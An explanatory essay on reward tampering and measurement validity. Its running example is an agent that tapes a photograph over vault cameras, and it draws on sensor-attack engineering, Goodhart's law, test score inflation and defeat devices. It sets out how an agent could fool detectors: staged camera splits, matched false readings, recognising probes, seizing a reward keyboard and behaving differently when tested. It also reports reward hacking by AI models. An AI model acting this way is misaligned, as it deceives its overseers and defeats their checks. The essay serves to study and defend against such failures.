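Looking inside the model may not reveal a photograph over the lens, so the owners could install more cameras. Suppose they have three, each with a 95% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, and the agent tapes a photograph of the diamond over every lens, so that all three show a diamond. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the diamond is there if the cameras could all have failed for the same reason.

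### Local independence

Models that combine several indicators often assume *local independence*, which means that the indicators are unrelated once the latent state is given. For three cameras,

$$P(o_1, o_2, o_3 \mid s) = P(o_1 \mid s)\, P(o_2 \mid s)\, P(o_3 \mid s)$$

Across all guarded nights, the images from clear cameras are correlated because the same diamond appears in them. Each camera shows a diamond on 78% of those nights, and two cameras both show one on 72%. If their images were unrelated, both would show one on only 61%. The correlation disappears among the nights when the diamond is in the vault. Each camera misses the diamond on 5% of those nights, and a miss by one doesn't make a miss by another more likely.

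Under local independence, each image of a diamond multiplies the odds that the diamond is there by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. After the agent has spent its time on photographs, the probability that the diamond is there starts at 0.40. One image raises it to 0.864, as in the one-camera example, and three raise it to 0.998. Under the model, an empty vault produces three false images about once in 1,000 nights, but the photographs produce them every night. If the modeller adds "photographs up" to the list of possible states, local independence holds again, because each camera's output is fixed in that state. Assuming local independence therefore means assuming that the list of states is complete.

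A more cautious model could allow for a common cause that forces every camera to show a diamond, without specifying what it is. Let c be the prior probability of such a cause, whatever the agent does, and b the probability of the diamond before anyone looks. If all n cameras show a diamond, the belief becomes

$$\frac{(1-c)\, b\, (0.95)^n + c\, b}{(1-c)\left[\, b\, (0.95)^n + (1-b)(0.10)^n \right] + c}$$

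This caution also makes the model slightly suspicious of honest cameras that agree, so guarding earns less than before. For three cameras:

| Prior probability of a common cause | Belief with all three lenses covered | Average belief for guarding | What a trained policy learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.998 | 0.800 | to use photographs |
| 10% | 0.852 | 0.781 | to use photographs |
| 30% | 0.666 | 0.747 | to guard |

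The two scores are equal when the prior is about 18%, so a designer who thought of a common failure but gave it a probability of 5% would have improved the model without changing what the policy learns.

### When agreement is too good

In the model with a 10% prior on tampering, belief that the diamond is present is highest with three unanimous cameras. It falls to 0.810 with ten and 0.530 with fifty, approaching the original 0.40. This happens because honest cameras make mistakes. If the diamond were present, fifty honest cameras would all show it only about 8% of the time, so perfect agreement among that many is evidence of tampering that affects them all.

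Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analyse this effect in general in *Too good to be true*, with a police line-up as one example. In the experiments they draw on, witnesses fail to identify the culprit in 48% of the line-ups that include him, and they estimate that witnesses pick an innocent suspect about 13% of the time. Suppose that 1% of line-ups are so biased that 90% of witnesses choose the suspect regardless of guilt. Starting from even odds, no number of unanimous witnesses can then raise the probability of guilt to 95%. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the probability of guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses and is lower with ten than with three. Gunn and colleagues use the same reasoning to defend a rule of ancient Jewish law under which the Sanhedrin acquitted a defendant if all its judges voted to condemn him.

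In the vault, too, a split between cameras can be better evidence of a diamond than unanimity. If two cameras show a diamond and the third doesn't, no common cause can be forcing all three to show one. The belief that the diamond is there is then 0.770, whatever prior the model gave to such a cause. For the model with a 30% prior, that is higher than the belief when all three cameras show a diamond. But an agent can stage a split. If it tapes the diamond's photograph over two lenses and a picture of an empty vault over the third, it earns 0.770 every time, which is more than the 0.747 it would earn for guarding the diamond. The tampering works because the model includes only a common cause that makes all three cameras show a diamond, not one that produces a split.

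Agreement between sensors is strong evidence when the sensors fail independently. Campbell and Fiske call for different methods for the same reason. A photograph of the diamond can fake the camera's image, but it can't fake the reading of a scale under the diamond. To fake both, the agent needs a second trick, such as leaving a stone of the same weight on the scale.

Having more models interpret one camera's footage does not provide the protection that additional sensors can. In an experiment in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), several AI agents read the same feed of information. They accepted a rumour more than half the time, whether they decided by majority vote or referred the question to a judge who could see the original material. The paper suggests that agents who pass on summaries should record which pieces of evidence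 support a conclusion and which connections they added themselves. A later reader could then tell whether several reports rest on the same observation.

### How many false readings a system can correct

Engineers who protect power grids and water systems usually assume that an attacker controls at most a certain number of sensors and can make them report anything. They then ask whether the remaining readings still determine the system's state. This approach avoids assigning probabilities to the attacker's behaviour.

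In the simplest case, the quantity being measured is fixed and the sensors have no noise. Suppose three scales each weigh the diamond, which weighs 20 grams, and the agent has altered at most one of them. The readings are 20, 20 and 35. A weight of 35 would require two false readings, so the owners can rule it out, and they also learn which scale to repair. Now suppose the agent has altered two scales, and the readings are 20, 35 and 35. If the owners still assume at most one false reading, they will conclude that the diamond weighs 35 grams and send the only unaltered scale for repair. If they allow for two false readings, they can't decide between 20 and 35.

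The general rule for p such sensors, of which an attacker controls up to s, is

$$p > 2s$$

To see why, suppose two different weights are both possible. Each must match at least p − s of the readings, and no reading can match both, so together they need 2(p − s) readings. There are only p readings, so this can happen only if p is no greater than 2s. When p is greater than 2s, only one weight is possible. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, point out that codes for correcting errors in transmitted data satisfy the same condition.

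Detecting tampering is easier than correcting for it. If the scales are noiseless, a single untampered scale will disagree with any that report a false weight, which proves that something is wrong. But if the agent has tampered with every sensor, neither detection nor correction is possible, as in the example with three covered cameras, where s equals p.

Engineers call a system *observable* if its sensor readings over time determine its state, even though each sensor may measure only part of it. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, prove that, for linear systems without other noise, the readings determine the state despite up to s corrupted sensors if and only if the system stays observable after the removal of *any* 2s sensors. The number is 2s because two explanations of the same readings could each treat a different set of s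 sensors as corrupted. At least p − 2s of the p sensors are then uncorrupted under both explanations, and if those sensors are enough to determine the state, both explanations must give the same state.

Suppose the diamond travels along a rail on a trolley, and the state consists of its position and speed. The owners can calculate the speed from two successive position readings, but they can't calculate where the trolley started from speed readings alone. With three position sensors and two speed sensors, they can correct one false sensor, because removing any two sensors leaves at least one position sensor. With two position sensors and three speed sensors, they can't, because the agent could add a metre to one position sensor's readings and the speed sensors wouldn't show which position sensor was wrong. Both systems have five sensors, so the number of sensors alone doesn't determine whether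 the owners can correct a false one.

Watching for longer can help when each sensor needs several readings to determine the state, but it can't raise the limit on false sensors to half or more. Liu (2025), in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, proposes a way past this limit "under proper conditions". One of the methods computes the state from many small groups of sensors and looks for an answer that occurs more than once. If five scales read 20, 20, 35, 50 and 61, and the last three are false, the method still finds the true value of 20 because the false readings all differ. An agent that set all three false scales to 35 would defeat it. In the vault, an agent would need only three prints of the same photograph to make the false readings match.

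Real sensors are also noisy, so even untampered ones rarely agree exactly. In *Sensor Attack Detection in the Presence of Transient Faults*, Park, Ivanov and colleagues (2015) have each sensor report an interval that should contain the true value. If one scale reports 19 to 21 grams and another reports 24 to 26, at least one must be wrong. Untampered sensors are sometimes wrong too, as when a satellite receiver enters a tunnel, so the method allows each sensor a certain number of errors in any short period. The detector raises an alarm only when two sensors disagree more often than their combined allowance. This prevents false alarms when the allowances are correct, but an attacker can stay within them. If a scale may be wrong once in every three readings, an agent can falsify every third reading indefinitely. Park and colleagues leave such attacks for later work.

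All these results depend on the limit s, which has to come from knowledge of what the attacker can reach. Fawzi and colleagues note that an attack on a sensor could equally be an attack on the link that carries its data. Three cameras that send their footage through one recorder may therefore count as a single sensor. In *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) recommend writing down a *trust model*, a list of the components that must be free of tampering for detection to work. They add that engineers developed older fault-detection methods for breakdowns and accidents, not for an attacker who can choose which sensors to affect. For an agent in training, the list should cover everything the agent could learn to reach, including the recorder and the program that compares the cameras' footage.

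### False readings and real changes

When a reading looks strange, either the sensor or the world may have changed. Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, distinguish the two by their consequences. Their model has a latent variable for each true value, marked with a star, and one reading of each. Normally every true value depends on its causes and on some noise, U, and the reading is accurate. Two switches, Z and W, are usually 0 and turn to 1 when something goes wrong:

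$$X_j^{*} = (1 - Z_j)\, f_j(\text{causes}_j, U_j) + Z_j\, O_j^{\text{mech}}$$

$$X_j = (1 - W_j)\, X_j^{*} + W_j\, O_j^{\text{meas}}$$

A *mechanistic anomaly* occurs when Z is 1 and replaces the true value with an unusual one, O, so anything that depends on the true value may also change. When W is 1, a *measurement anomaly* replaces only the reading and leaves everything else unchanged.

Suppose the diamond is shown every Sunday and most visitors come to see it. One week the camera shows an empty vault. If Sunday's ticket sales are normal, the camera was probably wrong, but if they collapse, the diamond is probably gone. Suhr and colleagues found similar patterns in records of New York taxi rides. One ride had a recorded distance of 9.4 miles in about twelve seconds, but its fare and coordinates fitted a very short trip, so their method classified the distance as a false reading. Another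 ride cost $52 for 1.8 miles. The method attributed this to a real change in how the fare was set, and the ride turned out to have been charged the flat fare for Kennedy airport.

Their main theoretical result is that unlimited data would, with rare exceptions, determine how often each kind of anomaly occurs at every variable that affects another. This result assumes that the analyst knows which variables cause which and how the system normally behaves. It also assumes polynomial relations between variables, bell-shaped noise, and the same bell-shaped distribution of unusual values for both kinds of anomaly. Individual cases may still be ambiguous, because an extreme but ordinary value can look like an anomaly.

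When a variable affects nothing else in the model, the data determine how often an anomaly of one kind or the other occurs, but not how often each kind does. For example, if the museum never exhibits the diamond and nothing else depends on it, owners who see an image of an empty vault have no consequences to check. Checking causes, such as whether the guard was awake, doesn't help either, because both kinds of anomaly replace the usual value with one that doesn't depend on those causes and has the same distribution in both cases. The owners therefore can't tell the two kinds apart, however much footage they collect.

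The method also assumes that anomalies are rare and independent, so it prefers explanations that involve few of them. Suppose each kind of anomaly has a probability of 0.01 at each variable, and ticket sales collapse one Sunday while the camera still shows a diamond. If something else kept visitors away, there was one anomaly, with a probability of about 0.01. If the diamond has gone and the camera is wrong, there were two, with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The method therefore starts with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the first explanation. But if the agent tapes up a photograph whenever it loses a diamond, the two anomalies always occur together. Their joint probability is then 0.01, and the odds should be even.

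An agent that also falsified the ticket records would leave no anomaly to explain. Suhr and colleagues included correlated causes in their robustness tests and report that the method tolerates several departures from its assumptions. Random correlations are a milder test than an agent that searches for the highest-scoring combination of false readings.

The model also assumes that nothing depends on the readings, so measurement anomalies have no further effects. Suhr and colleagues warn that this assumption fails if a recorded value feeds into a later part of the system. This happens by design in reinforcement learning when readings determine the reward. The false image raises the reward, the reward changes the policy, and the new policy changes what happens to the diamond. A drop in ticket sales a month later could then result from a false reading as well as from a real theft.

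### Probing the sensors

An operator or controller can also test sensors by taking an action and checking whether the readings change as expected. If an operator opens the valve that fills a tank, for example, the water level should rise. Urbina and colleagues use this example to show how the laws of physics can expose a false reading. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) describes a controller that tracks the probability that each sensor is under attack. When that probability is neither high nor low, the controller picks the action whose predicted readings differ most depending on whether the sensor is under attack. It considers only actions that should be safe in both cases.

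A probe can distinguish the two possibilities only if its effect depends on the state. Let h₁ be the estimate of the state without the suspect sensor and h₀ the estimate with it. In simplified form, the difference between their predictions after an action u is

$$\text{difference} = F + G\,u, \qquad G = C\left[\,g(\hat x^{h_1}) - g(\hat x^{h_0})\right]$$

where F is the difference that would exist anyway, g describes the effect of the action in a given state, and C converts states into readings. If the action has the same effect everywhere, G is zero and the probe adds nothing. Andersson and Dán tested their method on a pendulum balanced on a moving cart, where the effect of a push depends on the angle of the pendulum. It clearly outperformed methods that discounted suspicious readings or relied on predictions, especially when attacks lasted a long time.

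The owners of the vault could test their camera by taking the diamond out for a minute at random times. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that a photograph of the diamond is blocking the camera, and that an unblocked camera would show a diamond only 10% of the time when the diamond is out. One image of a diamond during a test would raise the probability of a photograph to 91%, and a second would raise it to 99%. The test would work as well on three cameras blocked by three photographs as on one, so it doesn't need sensors that fail separately. To pass the test and still hide a theft, the agent would have to remove its photograph whenever the owners took the diamond out and leave it up when a thief did. It would therefore need to recognize the tests, which is harder if they are random and look like thefts.

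Andersson and Dán assume that the attacker can alter any sensor but not the controller's actions or the detector, and that attacks on different sensors are independent. In the vault, the agent chooses the actions and is also the possible attacker. If a trained policy earns a score of 0.864 from a photograph, training will discourage it from making probes that might lower that score. Someone else has to choose the probes, and the agent must not be able to delay or predict them.

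### Feedback from other states

Probes test a sensor's connection to the world. A related idea is to get information about the value of a situation from somewhere outside that situation. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study agents whose rewards may be false in some states. If the true reward of state s is the dotted R, the agent observes

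$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

where C is a corruption function that can differ from state to state. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

Without some limit on the corruption, no agent can reliably do well. For every possible world, there is another in which all the true rewards are reversed, so that 0.9 becomes 0.1, and the corruption differs so that the robot observes the same rewards. The robot can't tell whether the shower's reward is false and baking cakes is good, or the reward for cakes is false and the shower really is wonderful. It therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and if it earns a true total of 90 over 100 steps in one, it earns 10 in the other. An agent's *regret* is the true reward it misses compared with the best policy for its world. By the theorem, every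 policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. Limiting the number of corrupt states isn't enough by itself, since an agent that uses Bayes' rule to allow for corruption may still do almost as badly as possible.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by visiting it, so the robot can get evidence about the shower only in the shower. With *decoupled feedback*, the agent can learn about one state while in another. For example, somebody could tell the robot in the kitchen that standing in the shower is worth nothing. Suppose that at most q states give false information. The agent can then learn the true reward of a state if it can get information about it from a state known to be safe, such as the laboratory, or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, most of the states must give true information, as with the scales.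 With q = 1, the robot might be told that the shower is worth 1 while in the shower, but 0 while in the kitchen and in the hall, and accept 0.

Everitt and colleagues count learning values from stories among the safer methods because a story can describe a state that the agent isn't in. Learning by watching a supervisor can be riskier, since a robot might misread what the supervisor does in one state, conclude that the state is very desirable, and stay there.

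Decoupled feedback would solve only part of the vault problem. The owners could tell the agent from their office that an empty vault with a photograph over the lens is worth nothing. But the theorem, like Everitt and Hutter's rule, applies to agents that know the state and are unsure of its value, while the owners need to find out whether the vault is empty. The limit q must also hold despite the agent's influence. If the agent could edit the guidance that the robot hears in every room, tampering once would corrupt all the rooms.

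### A test that is itself tampering

An agent can settle some questions about its reward only by doing what its designers want to prevent. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, imagine an agent whose operators judge its work and type a number at a keyboard as its reward. The agent could model the reward either as whatever number is entered at that keyboard or as how satisfied the operators are. Both models predict the same rewards as long as the operators type honestly, but they make different predictions about what would happen if the agent took over the keyboard and typed the number itself.

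An agent that maximizes expected reward may therefore try seizing the keyboard. Suppose ordinary work earns 0.8 per step under both models, and controlling the keyboard earns 1 per step under the first and 0 under the second. The agent has 100 steps left and can return the keyboard without lasting harm. If it only does ordinary work, it will earn 80. If it seizes the keyboard for one step to see what happens, it will earn 100 under the first model, because it will keep the keyboard, and 79.2 under the second, because it will lose one step's reward and go back to work. Seizing the keyboard has the higher expected reward if the first model has a probability of more than about 4%, so the agent's uncertainty about its reward gives it a reason to tamper.

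Asking the operators would not settle which model is right. They could describe the seizure of the keyboard and rate it worthless, but both models predict that they would be unhappy about it. The models differ on whether the operators' unhappiness affects the reward. Decoupled feedback could help only if the designers had built the agent to treat such ratings as defining its true reward.

Cohen and Hutter propose making the agent pessimistic. The agent ranks its models of the world by probability and, starting with the most probable, adds them to a set until their total probability exceeds a chosen level, β. It then picks the policy whose worst case across the set is best. If both models of the reward are in the set, the worst case is 79.2 for the experiment and 80 for ordinary work, so the agent leaves the keyboard alone. It can also defer to a mentor, such as a person, when it estimates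 that the mentor might do much better.

They call this argument about the keyboard informal, but they prove a related theorem about events that have never happened. For any such event that is simple enough for the agent's models to recognize, the agent can consider a world that is like the real one except that the reward is zero forever after the event. Nothing in its experience counts against that model. If the model is in the set, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most

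$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

where w(μ) is the prior probability of the true model and c is the prior probability of the gloomier model divided by that of the true one. As β approaches 1, the bound approaches zero. The designers don't have to list the events they fear, but the ideal agent takes too much computation to build for a complex world, and its caution applies to harmless novelties as well.

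The protection works only if the satisfaction model is in the set. Both models of the reward fit every honest day equally well, so ordinary experience never changes their relative probabilities, which come from the agent's prior. If the prior favoured the typed-number model by 96% to 4%, an agent with β set to 0.95 would keep only that model and take over the keyboard. Raising β to 0.97 would bring the satisfaction model back into the set and prevent the takeover.

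## How optimisation changes what a measure means

The number that operators type stops reflecting their satisfaction when an agent starts optimising it. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart described a broader version of this problem: a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Goodhart's law* now covers several failures. A high score may only overstate how satisfied the operators are, or the wrong policy may receive the highest score. A definition from psychometrics helps to distinguish these failures.

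### Invariance across policies

A questionnaire on childhood depression might ask whether the child cries easily. *Teaching Software Metrology* (2024) points out that a yes is a stronger sign of depression in a 19-year-old man than in a 6-year-old girl, so the item works differently for the two. *Measurement invariance* rules this out. If T is the construct, M the indicator and g the group a person belongs to, it requires

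$$P(M \mid T, g) = P(M \mid T) \quad \text{for every } g$$

One group may be more depressed than another, but people who are equally depressed must have the same chance of giving each answer. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) calls invariance a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations. It argues that nobody should read a machine-learning model's score on a personality test as they would a person's without checking for invariance first. (If the groups are dates, a failure of invariance is drift.)

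Researchers sometimes create the groups themselves. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) considers experiments that compare treated subjects with a control group, and notes that a difference in averages may mislead if one group's outcomes are in miles and the other's in kilometres. Replacing "group" with "policy" goes one step further. The step is an inference, since the paper is about experimental subjects and not about agents in training:

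$$P(o \mid s, \pi) = P(o \mid s) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi \text{ that training might reach}$$

The vault's camera meets this condition as long as every policy leaves the lens clear. A policy that keeps the diamond safe with probability p then earns an average of 0.10 + 0.85p for its images, so safer policies earn more. If a policy puts the photograph in front of the lens, the formula no longer holds.

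A state-based objective can survive that. A correct model ignores the image from a covered camera, so the belief's relation to the diamond also depends on the policy, yet the objective still ranks guarding first. A weaker condition is enough, namely that the average error is the same for every policy:

$$\text{bias}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[u(b) \mid \pi] - \mathbb{E}[u(s) \mid \pi]$$

The correct model has zero bias for both policies. The faulty model has zero bias for guarding and a bias of 0.864 − 0.40 = 0.464 for the photograph. The photograph is actually worse than guarding by 0.40, so the bias is just large enough to reverse their order, and the trained policy gains the remaining 0.064 by tampering.

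Experimenters can test for invariance if they have several indicators. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* recommends fitting one statistical model that gives both groups the same measurement parameters and another that lets the scale of the indicators and the size of their errors differ between groups. If the second model fits clearly better, the groups are not comparable. This test can miss tampering, though. If the agent makes every sensor respond exactly as it would to a safe diamond, including the occasional miss, both models will fit equally well and the analyst will mistake the tampering for a real improvement.

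### What selection does to a score

Invariance does not prevent disappointment. Suppose each policy's score, M, is its true value, G, plus a random error, e, and both G and e follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1). Half the variance in the scores is error, so the reliability is 0.5, and

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = \frac{1}{1+1}\, m = \frac{m}{2}$$

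A score of 4 implies an expected true value of 2, because a policy usually needs some luck as well as merit to score that high. This is true even though no policy has exploited the measure and it works the same way for all of them. The best of 1,000 such policies would have an average score of about 4.6 and an average true value of about 2.3.

A designer can still use the scores to choose between policies, because a policy that scores 4 has a higher expected true value than one that scores 3. Scoring each policy repeatedly also helps. The average of nine independent scores has an error variance of 1/9, so an average of 4 implies an expected true value of 3.6.

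Now suppose that 1% of the policies add 5 to their scores by tampering, and that their true values have the same distribution as those of the other policies.

| Score | True value if nobody tampers | Tamperers among policies with this score | True value with tamperers present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.50 | 3% | 1.41 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 30% | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 84% | 0.40 |

Over this range, a designer who requires a higher score gets a worse policy. Averaging more scores makes the problem worse, because it removes the luck that lets an honest policy reach 5 but leaves the tamperers' bonus unchanged. This example only involves selecting from a fixed set of policies. Reinforcement learning also makes high-scoring policies more common, so the tamperers' share would soon rise above 1%.

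### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways optimizing a proxy can break its relation to the goal. They call the person who relies on the proxy the *regulator*. The vault examples below are not from their paper.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Their example | In the vault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selection picks up noise along with the goal | (the formula M = G + noise) | The policy with the best run of images was partly lucky |
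| Extremal | Optimization reaches conditions in which the old relation fails | A wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design range | A policy floods the vault with light, and the glare looks like a diamond |
| Causal | The regulator's own action changes the relation | Building many windmills alters the wind speeds that the plans relied on | The owners buy a display case that shows off the diamond but also sparkles when empty |
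| Adversarial | Another agent changes the relation for its own ends | People breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones | The agent tapes up the photograph |

The disappointment in the first calculation is a regressional effect. Manheim and Garrabrant say such effects can't be avoided, because no practical measure is exact. Invariance can hold throughout, even when these effects occur.

Causal and adversarial effects can both produce a bias that differs between policies, and which label applies depends on who counts as the regulator, the party relying on the measure. If a teacher changes pupils' grades, the effect is causal when the teacher relies on the grades and adversarial when a school authority does. Taping the photograph over the lens breaks the causal chain from the diamond to the image. Editing the saved image would set the metric directly, and the reward would be the same.

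Extremal effects are harder to classify. A gauge that fails in high winds may have the same relation to the wind under every policy. But the designer learned that relation in ordinary weather, and policies differ in how far they take the world from ordinary conditions. The bias therefore still depends on the policy, even though nobody has altered the gauge. *Teaching Software Metrology* gives the similar example of a heart-rate sensor that becomes less accurate as the heart beats faster, which would distort a comparison of running shoes at different speeds.

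Most adversarial cases in reinforcement learning resemble the cobra bounty, because the designer's reward gives the agent its reason to interfere. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe an agent that has its own aims and knows how the regulator will choose. Suppose this agent helps to draw up the list of policies from which the owners will pick the highest scorer. It can keep policies that include something it wants and have an error that raises their scores. When the owners select for a high score, they also select for the error and for what the agent wants, even if nobody alters the camera.

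### School tests with consequences

High-stakes school testing is a long-running natural experiment in how optimisation changes what a measure means. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* defines *test score inflation* as gains on high-stakes exams that outpace gains on low-stakes ones, and finds a good deal of it in several American states with quite different testing systems.

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied an anonymous school district that was large, poor and urban. The district used a commercial test, "Test C", until the spring of 1986, then switched to another, "Test B", and published each school's results. Scores are in grade equivalents, where 3.7 is the national average for the spring of third grade and a difference of 0.1 is one academic month.

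In 1986 the median school scored 4.25 in third-grade mathematics on Test C. After Test B replaced Test C, the published median fell to 3.7, then recovered to 4.3 by 1990. But when researchers gave the old Test C to 840 pupils in 36 schools in 1990, the median school scored 3.83, about four months below the 1986 level. With both tests on norms of similar age, the gap between Test B and Test C was about six months.

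Pupils may not try on a test that doesn't count. To check this, the researchers gave another sample a parallel form of Test B, which had the same design but different questions and no consequences. The results stayed within a month of the official ones, so low effort probably doesn't explain the gap, although a little extra practice could have hidden some of its effect. This also suggests that teachers weren't just drilling the exact questions, because what they taught carried over to a new version of Test B, though not to Test C. In the vault example, the equivalent of a parallel form is a second camera of the same make, which would have confirmed what the first one showed.

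Another test covered the same mathematics as Test B but included open-ended questions. Such questions are harder, so the researchers first equated the two tests in other districts. Pupils still scored seven months lower on the test with open-ended questions than on Test B. The reading results were less clear. The median pupil did as well on Test C as on Test B in grade equivalents, and slightly worse in percentile rank. But the district's published reading scores had barely risen since 1987, so there was less of a gain to explain.

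Later comparisons mostly used the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that a sample of pupils takes and that carries no rewards or penalties for teachers. In Kentucky, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test between 1992 and 1994 but fell slightly on NAEP, Education Week (2008) reported. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) found that fourth-grade reading scores in Texas rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test between 1994 and 1998, depending on the ethnic group, but by 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP. Some of the Texas gains were real, since fourth-grade mathematics scores on NAEP rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations, much more than in the country as a whole, though they rose even more on the state test.

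Klein and colleagues explain why NAEP is a useful check on the state test. Texas teachers gave the state test to their own pupils, and its questions looked much the same from year to year. NAEP uses trained outsiders or district staff with no stake in the results, and each pupil answers only a sample of the questions, so the test can cover far more material than anyone could drill. Pupils may try less hard on NAEP, but if this is equally true every year, it lowers the scores without distorting the *change* in scores.

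Koretz argued in Education Week the same year that a better-designed test would not cure inflation by itself. Kentucky's standards-based test still produced some of the worst inflation in the literature. In his view, people can inflate scores only if they can partly predict the test. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Developing More Effective Test-Based Accountability* describes one response, a plan for "self-monitoring" assessments in which some questions serve as an audit of the rest and can locate inflation in individual schools.

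A gap between scores on two tests does not show what caused it. *Source of Lake Wobegon* argues that the evidence for blaming high stakes is thin and relies on the 1991 study, which named neither the district nor the tests. It also argues that people who blame high stakes dismiss deliberate cheating by educators. The objection has some force as a point about what happened, but it matters less for measurement, because coaching and cheating both raise scores without raising what pupils know. A more difficult objection is that the two tests may measure different skills, and that pupils may really have improved at what the state chose to teach.

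The best recent estimate separates noise from bias but leaves that question open. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared changes on state tests and NAEP from 2009 to 2024, excluding the pandemic years. State tests, which nearly every pupil takes, overstated the NAEP trend by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. NAEP's two-year changes were noisy, with a reliability of 0.49 over the whole period and 0.38 after 2015, against about 0.99 for the state tests if year-to-year scaling adds no error.

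A precise but biased test can estimate a trend better than an unbiased but noisy one if its bias is corrected. For the years after 2015, taking a state's own test at face value gave a typical error of 0.087 standard deviations in estimating its true NAEP trend, compared with 0.046 for NAEP's own figure. When Reardon and colleagues corrected the state figure for its average bias and pulled it toward the NAEP mean to allow for the imperfect correlation, the error fell to 0.025.

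A biased measure is still useful if somebody knows the bias. Here the bias can be measured against NAEP, and it rose from about zero in 2011–13 to 0.085 in 2013–15. The trained policy in the vault is a harder case, because the bias appears only once the policy has found the photograph, and a correction estimated from guarded nights would be zero.

### A car that recognized its test

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a notice of violation to Volkswagen over software in its cars. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) recounts that the software detected when a car was on a dynamometer, the rollers used in laboratory emissions tests, and changed the engine's settings. The cars emitted little in the laboratory and substantially more on the road. Regulators call such a component a *defeat device*.

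The laboratory's instruments were working. The car really did emit less while it was on the rollers, so the relation between the exhaust and the reading was the same whether or not a car was designed to cheat. But cheating changed the relation between emissions on the rollers and emissions in ordinary driving, which is the construct the law is meant to limit. A better gas analyser would not have helped, and neither would a second laboratory that followed the same procedure. The equivalent in the vault is an agent that leaves the camera alone but guards the diamond only on days when it expects an inspection.

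Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy with an independent study of cars on the road, without needing to know about the software. Their check was informative because it measured the same pollutants during normal use, so the software could not detect a test. The re-given Test C worked for a similar reason. It covered third-grade mathematics, as Test B did, but teachers had stopped preparing pupils for it.

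Ferrara extends the term to any AI system that distinguishes evaluation from deployment, secretly behaves differently in the two, and thereby does better on the evaluation's stated criterion. The definition applies whether or not anybody intended this, and one of the examples involves no scheming by a model. In April 2025 Meta submitted an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick to a public leaderboard, where it briefly ranked second, and released a different version to the public.

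### A diagnostic that failed with its proxy

Developers often monitor training with a second score that does not affect the reward. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, show that this can achieve little if the second score resembles the first. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to answer yes-or-no legal questions. They rewarded it only for citing cases, using legal jargon and writing at length, not for answering correctly.

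On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 0.500, the level expected from guessing, to 0.072 after training. Nearly all of the fall came from missing answers. The model gave an answer in the required form 90% of the time before training and 11% afterwards. It was maximizing the reward it had, but the experiment can't show that it did so by learning to avoid committing itself. Responses were limited to 256 tokens (short pieces of text) and the answer had to come last, so a model that had learned to fill the space may have run out of room.

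The researchers had designed a "Confidence Theater Score" to detect responses that looked lawyerly, whatever their quality. It combined citations, jargon and length, the same features the reward used, but in practice it depended almost entirely on length. They compared the score with correctness on a separate set of 84 questions. Before training, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. Afterwards, nearly every response scored about 0.99 and nearly every one was wrong, so a designer could no longer use the score to pick out trustworthy responses. The average score did rise, which would still have warned anyone watching for a jump toward the maximum.

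A second check tested whether citations were plausible. It found 12 case names in the trained model's responses to the 84 questions, and all 12 passed. However, the check only required each party's name to have at least three letters, and "Boxx v. Long" appeared five times. A proper test would have looked the names up in a database of real cases. The crudest statistic in the study, the share of responses that contained an answer, immediately showed the collapse. The reward had given the model no incentive to keep that share high. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a diagnostic must be structurally independent of the proxy it monitors. The study covers one model and one training run, so the effect sizes may not generalise, but the reason for the failure doesn't depend on them.

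A monitor for a state-based objective can fail in the same way. If the reward comes from one probe of a network's activations and the monitor is another probe trained on the same examples, a policy that fools the first is probably close to fooling the second.

### One phenomenon or several

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, think all these cases result from compression. A designer reduces a complicated goal to a simple score, so many different behaviours receive the same score, and optimisation finds whichever is easiest to produce. Feedback between the policy and its evaluator can then make the evaluator's blind spots permanent. Their survey arranges the results by what the policy exploits, from surface features such as length, through faked reasoning and the biases of a judge, to the tests, logs and sensors. The agents in METR's 2026 account,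 which tried to swap a test's target for a dummy, were working at this last level.

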